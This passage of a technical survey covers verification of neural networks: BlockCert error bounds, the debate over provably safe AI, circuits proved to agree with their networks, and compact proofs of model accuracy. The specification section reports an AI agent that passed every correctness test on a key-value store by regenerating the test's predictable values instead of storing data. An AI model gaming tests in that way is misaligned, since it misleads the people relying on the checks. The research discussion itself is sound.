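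CoVeNN cannot disprove a property. When a later part of the network fails, the activations that cause the failure may lie in a region of that part's box that no input to the network can reach, so the tool can only report "unknown".

### How errors grow through later blocks

An engineer might replace every block of a transformer (one layer's attention heads and MLP, together with their additions to the residual stream) with an approximate version, or surrogate. Even if each surrogate is close to its own block, the errors of the early ones pass through all the later ones. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) gives a theorem that bounds the total error.

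The theorem uses Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L × d. The small network f has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Let s_i be the stream after i original blocks and r_i the stream after i surrogates, starting from the same vector. Write B_i for the next block and C_i for its surrogate. The difference after one more step is

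r_(i+1) − s_(i+1) = [C_i(r_i) − C_i(s_i)] + [C_i(s_i) − B_i(s_i)].

The left bracket compares one function at two inputs, so its length is at most L_i times the distance between r_i and s_i. The right bracket compares the surrogate with the block at the same input, so its length is at most the block's own error, ε_i. If d_i is the distance between the streams after i blocks, then

d_(i+1) ≤ L_i d_i + ε_i.

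Since d_0 = 0, applying this three times gives

d_1 ≤ ε_0

d_2 ≤ L_1 ε_0 + ε_1

d_3 ≤ L_2 L_1 ε_0 + L_2 ε_1 + ε_2.

The pattern continues: multiply each block's error by the Lipschitz constants of all the later blocks, then add up the results.

If 22 blocks each have an error of 0.01 and every constant is 1, the total error is at most 22 × 0.01 = 0.22. If every constant is 2, the bound is 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^21) = 0.01 × 4,194,303, or about 41,943, and about half of that comes from the first block's error. Real blocks tend to be closer to the second case, because a block adds something to its input. If the added part has constant K, the simplest bound on the whole block's constant is 1 + K, which is always above 1. In proofs that rely on an explanation of a model, the noise that the explanation leaves out compounds in a similar way.

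Andric states the theorem for error bounds that hold over the whole space, but the derivation uses ε_i only at s_i, an activation that the original model produces. It is therefore enough for the error bound to hold on an over-approximation of those activations. The Lipschitz constant has to hold on a somewhat larger region that also contains the drifted activations r_i. A list of recorded activations isn't enough for either, unless the claim is limited to the recorded inputs.

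### What BlockCert's certificates contain

Andric proved the theorem in Lean 4, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. BlockCert, the software that accompanies it, is meant to supply the errors. It runs a model on a set of prompts, records the stream before and after each block, and stores a surrogate of the block as arrays of weights, masks and position tables that a short Python program can execute. It then feeds the recorded inputs to the surrogate and measures, for each token, the distance between the surrogate's output and the block's. Three coverage measures summarise the comparison:

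- Activation coverage is the share of tokens whose error stays below a threshold such as 0.01.
- Path coverage is the share of tokens for which all discrete choices agree, such as which positions the attention mask allows.
- Loss coverage starts from the model's loss, its penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. It is the share of the total loss that falls on tokens whose loss barely changes (by at most 0.001, say) when the surrogate replaces the block.

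For the larger models, a block usually counts as certified if its activation coverage is at least 0.94 and its loss coverage is at least 0.9. The certificate is a small file containing the model's name, a description of the prompts, the thresholds, the measurements and a SHA-256 hash of each data file. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. Anyone with the files can recompute the hashes and measurements and compare them with the certificate.

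These certificates are measurements on traced prompts, not proofs, as Andric says. A user can match the hash to confirm that they have the same files, and match the measurement to confirm that the experiment is repeatable, but neither check shows how the surrogate would behave on another prompt.

The surrogates are also no simpler than the blocks they copy. In every experiment, the surrogate has the same architecture as the block and an exact copy of its weights, so close agreement is expected. Andric attributes all remaining error to numerical differences between the two programs. The agreement is a useful test of whether the short Python program implements a transformer block correctly, but someone who wants to know what the block does still has as many unexplained numbers to read as before.

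| Model | Blocks | Prompts | Activation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Block 0 | 2 | Almost exactly 1 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | All 22 | 4 short prompts (90 tokens) and 10 stress prompts (251 tokens) | About 0.945 to 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0, 5 and 10 | The same two sets | Above the 0.94 threshold |

GPT-2's block 0 had a mean error of about 0.0000002. Andric also tested several other GPT-2 blocks but gives no separate figures for them. TinyLlama's lowest coverage was about 0.91, at block 15 on a prompt full of safety-related phrases, although loss coverage stayed at 1. When Andric rebuilt TinyLlama entirely from surrogates, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on the stress prompts was 253.1618, within 0.00006 of the original's. In a separate run with selected blocks replaced, the two streams differed by as much as 2.13.

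Some of the published errors are inconsistent. For block 15, a summary table lists 0.024 as the largest error on any token, but Andric elsewhere reports 0.0238 as the average error on the stress prompts, with 95.5% of tokens within the threshold. If the threshold was 0.01, some token must have had an error of about 0.3 or more to produce that average. The values of ε_i that Andric enters into the theorem may therefore be averages, but the theorem requires maxima.

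The Lipschitz constants are a bigger obstacle. For five of TinyLlama's blocks, Andric combined a bound on the attention part with an MLP bound certified by the verification library auto-LiRPA, and obtained constants between 160,000 and 600,000. The MLP bounds hold only inside a ball of radius 1, so these constants don't cover every activation. Multiplying block 0's error of 0.002 by the constants of just the other four blocks gives a bound of about 6 × 10^18, which is too large to be useful for a model whose measured error was 2.13.

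Another of Andric's experiments suggests how loose the constants are on ordinary prompts. He scaled the output of block 15's MLP to 0.33 of its normal size to see whether TinyLlama would refuse more harmful requests. By a simple keyword test, refusals rose from 0 to 3 out of 12, with no loss on 12 harmless requests. Similar edits to Llama-3.2-3B had no effect. The edit moved the block's output by about 4.26 and the model's final vector by at most about 42.23, so the six blocks in between multiplied the change by at most about ten, an average of less than 1.5 times per block. This too is a measurement rather than a bound, and an adversary could look for a prompt on which the change grows much faster.

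### Whether anyone can specify safety in the world

Even a complete proof about a whole model is only as useful as its specification. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes running powerful AI only if it comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets human requirements, and only on hardware that blocks anything else. Neural networks would still do the learning. Other AI systems would then use mechanistic interpretability to convert what a network had learned into ordinary code, and search for a proof that the code meets its specification. Humans would still write the specification, with AI assistance.

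They expect the conversion to cause little loss of performance, because they think a network's advantage is how easily it learns, and ordinary code can run the finished algorithm just as fast. They also point out that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. For example, one checker for the proof language MetaMath is 300 lines of Python. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a system that turned a trained network into Python and proved that the code correctly adds numbers of any size. He called this a toy example.

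Their claim that this is the only path to controllable AI rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, it fails in some situation that the axioms allow, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI might find that situation. This argument works well for a computer with a complete description, but less well for a laboratory or a city, where the axioms describe only part of what is there. A property may then be unprovable only because it fails in a situation that could never arise, and a proved property can still leave people exposed to a danger that the axioms omit.

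Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, bases his objection on that gap between symbols and the world. His main example is the Mars lander Perseverance. Engineers used a formal tool to check that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they had no proof that it would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk. He thinks the prospects are much worse for biology. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body over years, while a leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. He also asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

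In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that if a proof depends on a model of the world, someone must still show that the model is accurate. He would rather put that effort into listing threats directly, though he likes formal verification and wants it to be one of the methods used. He also doubts that explicit software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

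A commenter on Dickson's post replied that he had attacked a stronger claim than the one being made. A DNA synthesiser that provably refuses to make certain known pathogens needs a precise list of sequences, not a simulation of a body. That seems right about the narrow claim, but Tegmark and Omohundro also write of refusing any design that is not provably safe for humans, and Dickson is criticising that broader claim. A synthesiser that only checks a list would still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had put on it.

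Defenders can add that engineers can design new systems with a proof in mind instead of having to verify existing ones. This answer is convincing for requirements about the system itself, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example "Nobody gains access without valid credentials", which is easy to write down. It is less convincing for a requirement that a program never harm anything else, because the proof would need a description of everything else, including other people's undiscovered bugs.

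By 2026 both sides were paying more attention to the specification. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The agent made it six times faster and passed every correctness test, but its program regenerated the test's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. The written requirements did not say that the store must keep what clients give it, and the test data did not resemble real data. The program could also have passed formal verification against the same requirements and assumptions about the data. Krentsel and colleagues conclude that a proof can show that a program meets its stated requirements under stated assumptions, but that in an open and changing world nobody can generally certify that the requirements or the assumptions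 are complete. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) raises the same problem for "Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 framework by Dalrymple and colleagues: a system can pass its verifier and still be catastrophic if its model of the world is wrong.

The largest public programme in this area has also narrowed its aims. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to developing tools for modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity, where much of the environment is software. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, and people will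 have to audit both. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

Proving that a rewrite matches a component avoids much of this dispute, because the original component is the specification and its weights are known exactly. This also means that an exact rewrite reproduces the original's mistakes. Someone still has to choose which inputs the proof covers, and a valid proof can be irrelevant to the running model if those inputs are chosen poorly.

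## Circuits proved to agree with the full network

Researchers usually find a circuit by switching off parts of a network and checking whether its behaviour stays the same. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for transformers, which treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and the edges are the paths between them through the residual stream. The researcher runs the model on a prompt and on a corrupted version of it, then replaces some edges' values on the original prompt with their values on the corrupted one. If the output stays close to the original over a set of prompt pairs, the edges left alone count as the circuit.

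A circuit that agrees with the full network on a set of samples can disagree with it after a very small change to an input. At the input (0.6, 0.6), only the neuron ReLU(x2) is active in the small network f from earlier, and f returns 0.6. A circuit made of that neuron alone, with the other two set to zero, also returns 0.6. If x1 rises by 0.01 and x2 falls by 0.01, the circuit returns 0.59, but f returns 0.59 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.6096, because the neuron ReLU(x1 − x2) has become active.

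In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan keep the deletion procedure but delete a component only if a verifier proves that the remaining circuit still agrees with the network over a continuous region.

### Input robustness and patching robustness

Write G(z) for the full network's output on an input z, and C(z; a) for the circuit's output when the activations outside the circuit have the values a. A circuit is input-robust if, for one fixed choice of a,

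|C(z; a) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Z is a union of small regions, one around each of several sample inputs. In the experiments, each region contains the images whose pixels all differ from the sample's by at most ε. Input-robustness is equivalence within a tolerance δ between a circuit and the network that contains it. Around (0.6, 0.6), with ε = 0.01, the one-neuron circuit of f is input-robust for δ = 0.02 but not for δ = 0.01.

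The definition depends on a, which Hadad and colleagues set to zero when they test input robustness. Other researchers have criticised zero as arbitrary, since the outside neurons may never take that value in the running network. Patching robustness therefore keeps each sample input x fixed and lets the outside activations vary:

|C(x; a) − G(x)| ≤ δ for every a in H(Z′) and every sample x.

H(Z′) contains every set of outside activations that the full network produces on some input in a region Z′.

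### Putting two networks in one query

Both definitions compare two functions, but most verifiers bound the output of one network. Bounding the two outputs separately would ignore the fact that they come from the same input. Even if the circuit were all of f, separate bounds over the square from −1 to 1 would allow the outputs to differ by 2, since each could be anything from −1 to 1.

Hadad and colleagues avoid this with what they call a siamese encoding. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, replace the components missing from the copy with constants, and feed the same input z to both. This forms a single larger network with twice as many outputs. The verifier then searches Z for an input on which the outputs of the two halves differ by more than δ. If no such input exists (the query is UNSAT), the circuit is input-robust.

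For patching robustness, the combined network has two inputs. The circuit's copy takes the fixed sample x, while the full network takes z, which can be anything in Z′. Extra connections carry the values of the non-circuit components from the full network to the matching places in the copy. The verifier compares the copy's output with G(x), a constant computed beforehand. To prove both kinds of robustness at once, Hadad and colleagues use three branches. One full network supplies the patches, while a second full network and the circuit share an input.

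### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The whole network agrees with itself, so a proof of agreement is only useful if the circuit is small. Call a circuit faithful if it passes whichever test the researcher has chosen. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality, each stricter than the one before:

- A faithful circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful.
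- It is locally minimal if removing any single component makes it unfaithful.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components, of any size, makes it unfaithful.
- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit in the network has fewer components.

The example network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six nodes. The output combines the nodes by XOR (written ⊕), which returns 1 if an odd number of its arguments are 1.

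v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2

v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the network returns x2. A circuit is faithful here if it returns x2 on all four inputs when the deleted nodes are set to 0.

| Circuit | Strictest kind of minimality | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All six nodes | Quasi | Removing v1 changes the output, but removing v6 doesn't |
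| v1, v2, v3 | Local | No single node can go, but v2 and v3 can go together |
| v2, v4 | Subset | x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2, and no smaller part of this pair returns x2 |
| v1 | Cardinal | One node is enough, and an empty circuit returns 0 |

Hadad and colleagues instead illustrate quasi-minimality with the circuit v1 to v5. That circuit is locally minimal too, since removing any one of its five nodes changes the output. The example also contains two faithful circuits, v1 alone and the pair v2 and v4, that share no nodes and compute x2 in different ways.

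### Searching for a small circuit

Greedy search starts with the full network and visits each component once, usually from the output backwards. It deletes a component if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit is faithful. Exhaustive search repeats these passes until a pass deletes nothing. For each component still in the circuit, the verifier has then failed to prove that the final circuit would stay faithful without it.

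Binary search needs far fewer queries. It puts the components in order and tests whether the first half can be removed together. If so, it tries a longer stretch, and if not, a shorter one. It stops when it finds a number k such that the circuit still passes the test with the first k components removed but fails when component k + 1 is removed too.

| Search | Queries for n components | Guarantee | Result on the XOR network |
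|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | n | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | v1 to v5, after 6 queries |
| Exhaustive | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | Locally minimal | v1 to v5, after 11 queries |
| Binary | About log2 n | Quasi-minimal | v1 to v3, after 2 queries |

The results in the last column assume that each search starts from v6. Only v6 can be removed on its own, so greedy and exhaustive search stop at five nodes whatever order they follow. Binary search begins by removing v6, v5 and v4 together, which takes out a cancelling pair, and ends with a smaller circuit despite its weaker guarantee. This is luck, because binary search would keep all six nodes if it started from v1.

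Tan and colleagues show that when two paths in a transformer enter the same component, the effect of altering both can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Cancelling pairs are an extreme case of this. A method that scores each edge independently can therefore misjudge such paths.

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied this loop to the pixels of an image before it was used on circuits. The program lets one more pixel vary at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the prediction could change. If it could, the program adds that pixel to the explanation. For a handwritten 2, the explanation included dark background pixels as well as the stroke, because a white mark in the wrong place could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3.

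### When adding a component can break a circuit

Greedy search gives a much stronger guarantee if adding components to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues call a test with this property monotonic, and they prove that greedy search then returns a subset-minimal circuit, meaning one that contains no smaller faithful circuit. If the result did contain a smaller faithful circuit, it would also have at least one component outside that circuit. When the search tried to delete that component, every part of the smaller circuit would still have been present. By monotonicity, the remaining components would have been faithful, so the search would have deleted the component.

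The XOR test isn't monotonic, since v1 alone is faithful but adding v2 makes the circuit return x2 ⊕ x1. Hadad and colleagues prove that a test requiring both input and patching robustness is monotonic if the patching region Z′ contains the input region Z and the network's activations over Z′ are "closed under concatenation". The second condition means that if some components take their values from one input in Z′ and others from another, a single input in Z′ must produce the whole combination.

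Closure under concatenation is very demanding. In an ordinary layered network, the first layer's values determine the second layer's, so combining the first layer from one input with the second layer from another gives a possible state only if both inputs produce the same second layer. The condition therefore fails unless every layer after the first is constant over the region. Hadad and colleagues do not check the condition for the networks they test. Without it, a test may still be monotonic, but the proof no longer guarantees that it is.

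A monotonic test also makes it possible to find the smallest faithful circuit without trying every circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network makes it unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. If it contained none from some blocking set, we could add every other component outside that set and the circuit would, by monotonicity, stay faithful, which contradicts the definition. Conversely, a circuit that contains a component from every blocking set is faithful, because otherwise the components outside it would form a blocking set with no component in the circuit. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set that contains a component from every blocking set, known as a minimum hitting set. For example, if the blocking sets were {a} and {b, c}, the smallest circuits would be {a, b} and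 {a, c}.

The algorithm tests groups of one component, then two, then three, and passes the blocking sets it finds to a hitting-set solver. If the set the solver returns is a faithful circuit, it is cardinally minimal. Otherwise, its size is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit.

Without monotonicity, both conclusions can be false. On the XOR network, removing any one of v1 to v5 changes the output, so the algorithm would record five blocking sets of one node each and give five nodes as the minimum circuit size, when the true minimum is one. Greedy search also stops at five nodes, so both methods would give the same wrong answer.

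Hadad and colleagues ran the algorithm on 50 images of handwritten digits, using a network with 34 neurons and therefore 6,579 groups of up to three. No circuit they found was smaller than the lower bound, and some greedy circuits equalled it. A monotonic test would produce this result, but an exact match can also occur when the bound is wrong, as in the XOR network.

### Results on four image networks

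The main experiments used networks for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TaxiNet (runway images for guiding a taxiing aircraft). The components were neurons in the MNIST network, which has 10,479 parameters, and filters in the others. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image. All the experiments used α,β-CROWN as the verifier.

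Each circuit covers three images from the same class, or three runway images on which TaxiNet's error was small. Hadad and colleagues ran greedy search twice on each group of images. Before each deletion, one run tested only on the three images, while the other required a proof over the regions around them. They then used the verifier to check whether the circuits found by testing were also input-robust.

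| Network | Components | Average size, by testing | Share robust, by testing | Average size, by proof | Average time, by proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the circuits found by proof are robust, as the procedure guarantees. They are only slightly larger than those found by testing, so their main drawback is computing time. Testing took less than a third of a second on average. The comparison somewhat favors proof, because the tests used only the original images. Also testing a few hundred altered images, or searching for harmful alterations, might have reduced the difference in robustness with little extra computing time, though without a guarantee.

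For patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared the proofs with two common practices, which set the activations outside the circuit either to zero or to their average over 100 training images.

| Network | Zero: size and share robust | Average: size and share robust | Proof: size | Proof: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 | 90 minutes |
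| GTSRB | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 | 3 minutes |

The percentages exclude circuits on which the verifier timed out, which were at most 5% of cases for input robustness but 31% for patching robustness on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 circuits in this table also keep about 90% of the network's filters, so they are barely simpler than the full network.

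### How much the proofs cover

The regions are small, and the circuits grow quickly as the regions grow. The MNIST figures for input robustness are for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. With changes of up to 0.05, none of the circuits found by testing were robust, and those found by proof grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. For TaxiNet, doubling the permitted change from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the average circuit size to 7.9 of 8 filters.

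The tolerances are also wide. For the three classifiers, the proofs bound only the logit of the correct class, which may move by up to 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by up to 5 on GTSRB in the input experiments. The softmax function exponentiates logits, so a shift of 5 multiplies a class's weight by about 148 before rescaling. A circuit could satisfy this bound and still predict a different class. In another MNIST experiment, Hadad and colleagues required the circuit to keep the correct class ahead of its closest rival by half the original margin. Under this requirement, 73% of the circuits found by testing were robust. They averaged 5.2 neurons, while those found by proof averaged 12.0.

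Patching robustness has a more basic weakness when the patches come from inputs close to the sample. In the earlier example of f at (0.6, 0.6), if the activations outside the circuit come from any input z within 0.01 of that point, an empty circuit returns f(z). This is always between 0.59 and 0.61, so the circuit passes with δ = 0.01 although it computes nothing. In one case in the minimality experiment, the procedure similarly deleted every component of the MNIST network, and Hadad and colleagues left that case out of their results.

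The MNIST circuit sizes follow the same pattern. Patching-robust circuits averaged 11.3 neurons when the patches came from inputs within 0.005 of the sample, and 23.2 when they came from inputs within 0.05. With nearby patches, the neurons outside the circuit still carry almost correct information about the image, so a proof of patching robustness does not establish that the circuit could do the task without that information. For this reason, researchers who patch with a corrupted prompt usually choose one with a different correct answer.

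A proved circuit is still a collection of weights. To find out what one was doing, Hadad and colleagues compared the circuit found by proof with the one found by testing for a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird. The proved circuit had one extra filter in the first layer, which responded strongly to the area below the bird, where much of the alteration to the image was concentrated. They suggest that the filter may help stabilise the signal there. This is a reasonable guess about one filter on one image, but far from a program that a person could run in place of the circuit.

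### Computational limits and related guarantees

Each query in these searches is a verification problem, so it is already hard in the worst case. Finding the smallest circuit also requires choosing among subsets of neurons, and a network with just 34 neurons has about 17 billion subsets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard such searches are for any algorithm. It also introduces quasi-minimality and the binary search, which make the problem manageable by lowering the goal. The search needs only about log2 n queries, but it guarantees only one indispensable component.

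In an earlier conference talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) reported proofs that understanding a system through its circuits remains computationally hard even when many practical obstacles are removed. They also reported that the task is inapproximable, meaning roughly that no efficient method can guarantee an answer close to the best one. These are worst-case results, like the NP-completeness of verification.

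A different guarantee addresses the choice of examples, because circuit discovery can return a different circuit after a researcher adds or removes a few equivalent examples. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) limits this by running any discovery method many times on random subsets of the dataset, dropping each example with probability p in each run. A component is in the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, out if it is absent from more than that share, and undecided otherwise. The certificate covers any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down.

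With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. In 59% of the runs, all five changed examples drop out and the result is the same as before, so the component's share can fall by at most 41 percentage points, from 95% to 54%, which is still a majority. Because 54% is below the 95% threshold, the component could become undecided, but it could not switch from in to out. Anani and colleagues, however, state that the decision about a certified component does not change at all. The guarantee holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence, since the shares are estimated from a limited number of runs.

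This method needs no verifier and works on larger models. Anani and colleagues tested it on image networks and the smallest GPT-2, and measured up to 56% higher accuracy on unusual images and up to 80% fewer edges in language circuits. However, their certificate guarantees only that the search is stable, not that the circuit agrees with the network, which is what Hadad and colleagues prove. A search could return the same circuit for every permitted change to the dataset even if that circuit disagrees with the network on inputs outside the dataset.

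## Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The proofs described so far use only the weights, not any understanding of how the network works. Branch and bound needed three cases to prove that the small network f never exceeds 1. We can prove the same thing in a line or two if we notice that the last two terms of f add up to x2, which is a small explanation of how f works.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this to grade explanations. They consider an explanation of a model good if it allows a short proof that the model has high accuracy. It doesn't matter how the researcher found the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which discusses the virtues an explanation should have, points out that the method measures accuracy and simplicity together.

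### The parts of a compact proof

The theorems have the form

average over inputs t of score(correct answer, M(t)) ≥ b,

where M is the model and b is the bound. In the experiments, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and all inputs are equally likely, so b is a guaranteed accuracy. Unlike the earlier specifications, this one allows some failures, and a bound of 0.95 does not tell a user which inputs are safe.

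A proof starts with a program C that reads a model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running C on the trained weights gives b, a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and a record of that run completes the proof. The argument is short compared with the record, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs. They measure its tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy.

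An explanation is useful if it leads to a program that gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy well above 0 with much less computation than running the model on every input. Running every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation, while a program that always returns 0 gives a valid bound for every model with no computation.

Researchers often test an explanation by ablation, replacing whatever the explanation leaves out, usually with zeros or averages. Gross and colleagues describe a compact proof as a "pessimal ablation" because it sets the unexplained parts to whatever values would hurt accuracy most. If accuracy is still high, the explanation accounts for it, and the result can't be due to a favorable choice of replacement values.

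### How a transformer finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, a residual stream of 32 numbers, and no MLP or layer normalisation. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run them all. The models' average accuracy is 0.9992.

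The model gives its answer at the last position. Three paths contribute to the logits there: the head's query-key circuit, its value-output circuit, and a direct path from the last number that bypasses the head.

On the query-key side, raising a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4 before the softmax rescales the weights. The scores barely depend on the last number, which supplies the query, or on the order of the numbers. The value-output side copies the attended number to the output. Attending fully to a number puts its logit about 22 above the average of the others. Entries in the direct path are typically about 2.5 in size.

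For the input (12, 41, 40, 7), these average figures imply that 41 gets 77% of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest. Copying then adds about 17 to the logit of 41 and about 5 to that of 40, so 41 has a comfortable lead. The input (40, 41, 40, 40) is much harder because 41 gets only 53% of the attention and the three 40s share 47%. The lead shrinks to about 1.5, which the direct path could reverse. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one input in 7,000 has a maximum that small.

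### Three proofs for the same models

The brute-force proof takes nothing from this explanation. It runs all 16.8 million inputs, which costs about 2^47 operations, or 140 trillion.

The cubic proof relies on the three paths and on the fact that the head computes a weighted average. Fix the largest number, the last number and one wrong answer. Let w_j be the attention weight at position j before rescaling, let D_j be how much the number at j favours the wrong answer over the right one, and let e be the same quantity for the direct path. The wrong answer wins or ties if

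(Σ_j w_j D_j) / (Σ_j w_j) + e ≥ 0.

The weights are positive, so we can multiply through by their sum:

Σ_j w_j (D_j + e) ≥ 0.

Each position now contributes a separate term. Ignoring the small effects of order, suppose we overwrite all the remaining numbers with whichever of them has the largest term. The sum can only rise, so if the model is still right after the change, it was right on the original input. C therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For (12, 41, 40, 7), it is enough to check (12, 41, 12, 7) and (40, 41, 40, 7).

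There are 87,360 ways to choose a largest number, a last number and a smaller third number. For each choice, C checks different numbers of copies of the third number, using the least favourable order. This loses little accuracy because order hardly matters in these models. The proof still excludes some inputs that the model gets right, because one failure among the simplified inputs rules out every input that depends on it. The average bound is 0.9531, and the proof takes about 2^25 operations, a reduction of roughly four million times.

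The sub-cubic proofs avoid looping over every combination of three numbers, because the count grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. They use the finding that attention rises steadily with a number's size and hardly depends on the last number. A third number well below the maximum gets little attention, so C puts all such numbers in one group and assumes the worst case for the value-output side's contribution from them. It also replaces the direct path's contribution with the worst that any last number could make.

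Assuming the worst about two quantities separately can give a much looser bound than necessary if they depend on the same input. Suppose C needs the minimum of 10y + (z − 10y), where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between −1 and 1. The true minimum is −1. Minimising the two parts separately gives 0 − 11 = −11, which would require y to be 0 in one part and 1 in the other. Averaging the second part over z gives −10y. Moving that average into the first part leaves 0 and z, whose separate minima add up to −1. This step alone raises the bound from 0.349 to 0.702.

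| Proof | Average proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2^47 |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2^25 |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2^21 |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging step | 0.349 | 2^21 |
| Sub-cubic with a simplified query-key side | 0.675 | 2^22 |

The proof in the last row uses more of the explanation but gives a slightly worse bound and takes no less computation. It simplifies the query-key scores to a single pattern that depends only on the size of the attended number. Most of the remaining computation is on the value-output side, where Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound the copying and had to multiply out the matrices. They also had no short explanation of how the weights do the copying, and they see the two gaps as connected.

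Brute force is practical for four numbers, but for twenty it would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof gives an average bound of 88.4% on the twenty-number models in under two minutes.

To measure how much of a model each proof leaves unexplained, the paper counts the free numbers needed to describe the model's behaviour once the proof's assumptions hold. Brute force leaves 2^30, which is 64 logits for each of the 2^24 inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 2^14 and the sub-cubic proof about 2^13. Across the 102 proof strategies tried, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained. Bounds also depended on how faithful the explanation was. Proofs that treat the query-key scores as a single pattern gave tighter bounds on models whose scores were close to a single pattern, although in the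 clearest case this accounted for only 41% of the variation. The paper reports that the proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights about the models.

### An MLP that approximates an integral

The Max-of-4 models have no MLP. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied a one-layer transformer that does have one and adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Its attention weights are fixed, so the MLP's 512 ReLU neurons are the only nonlinear part. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into these neurons and what comes out, but they had established the step in between only by running the model on every input.

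The model represents a number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(ka) and sin(ka), where k is a whole multiple of 2π/59. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point at the angle k(a + b)/2. The MLP doubles this angle to k(a + b), which the model needs to score a candidate answer c.

Each neuron has a phase φ_i. Its input is roughly proportional to cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ_i), and its output weight for the answer c is roughly proportional to cos(kc + 2φ_i). Yip and colleagues found this factor of two in the trained weights. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons resembles the way students first learn to approximate the area under a curve, with one rectangle per neuron. The curve's exact area is

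∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

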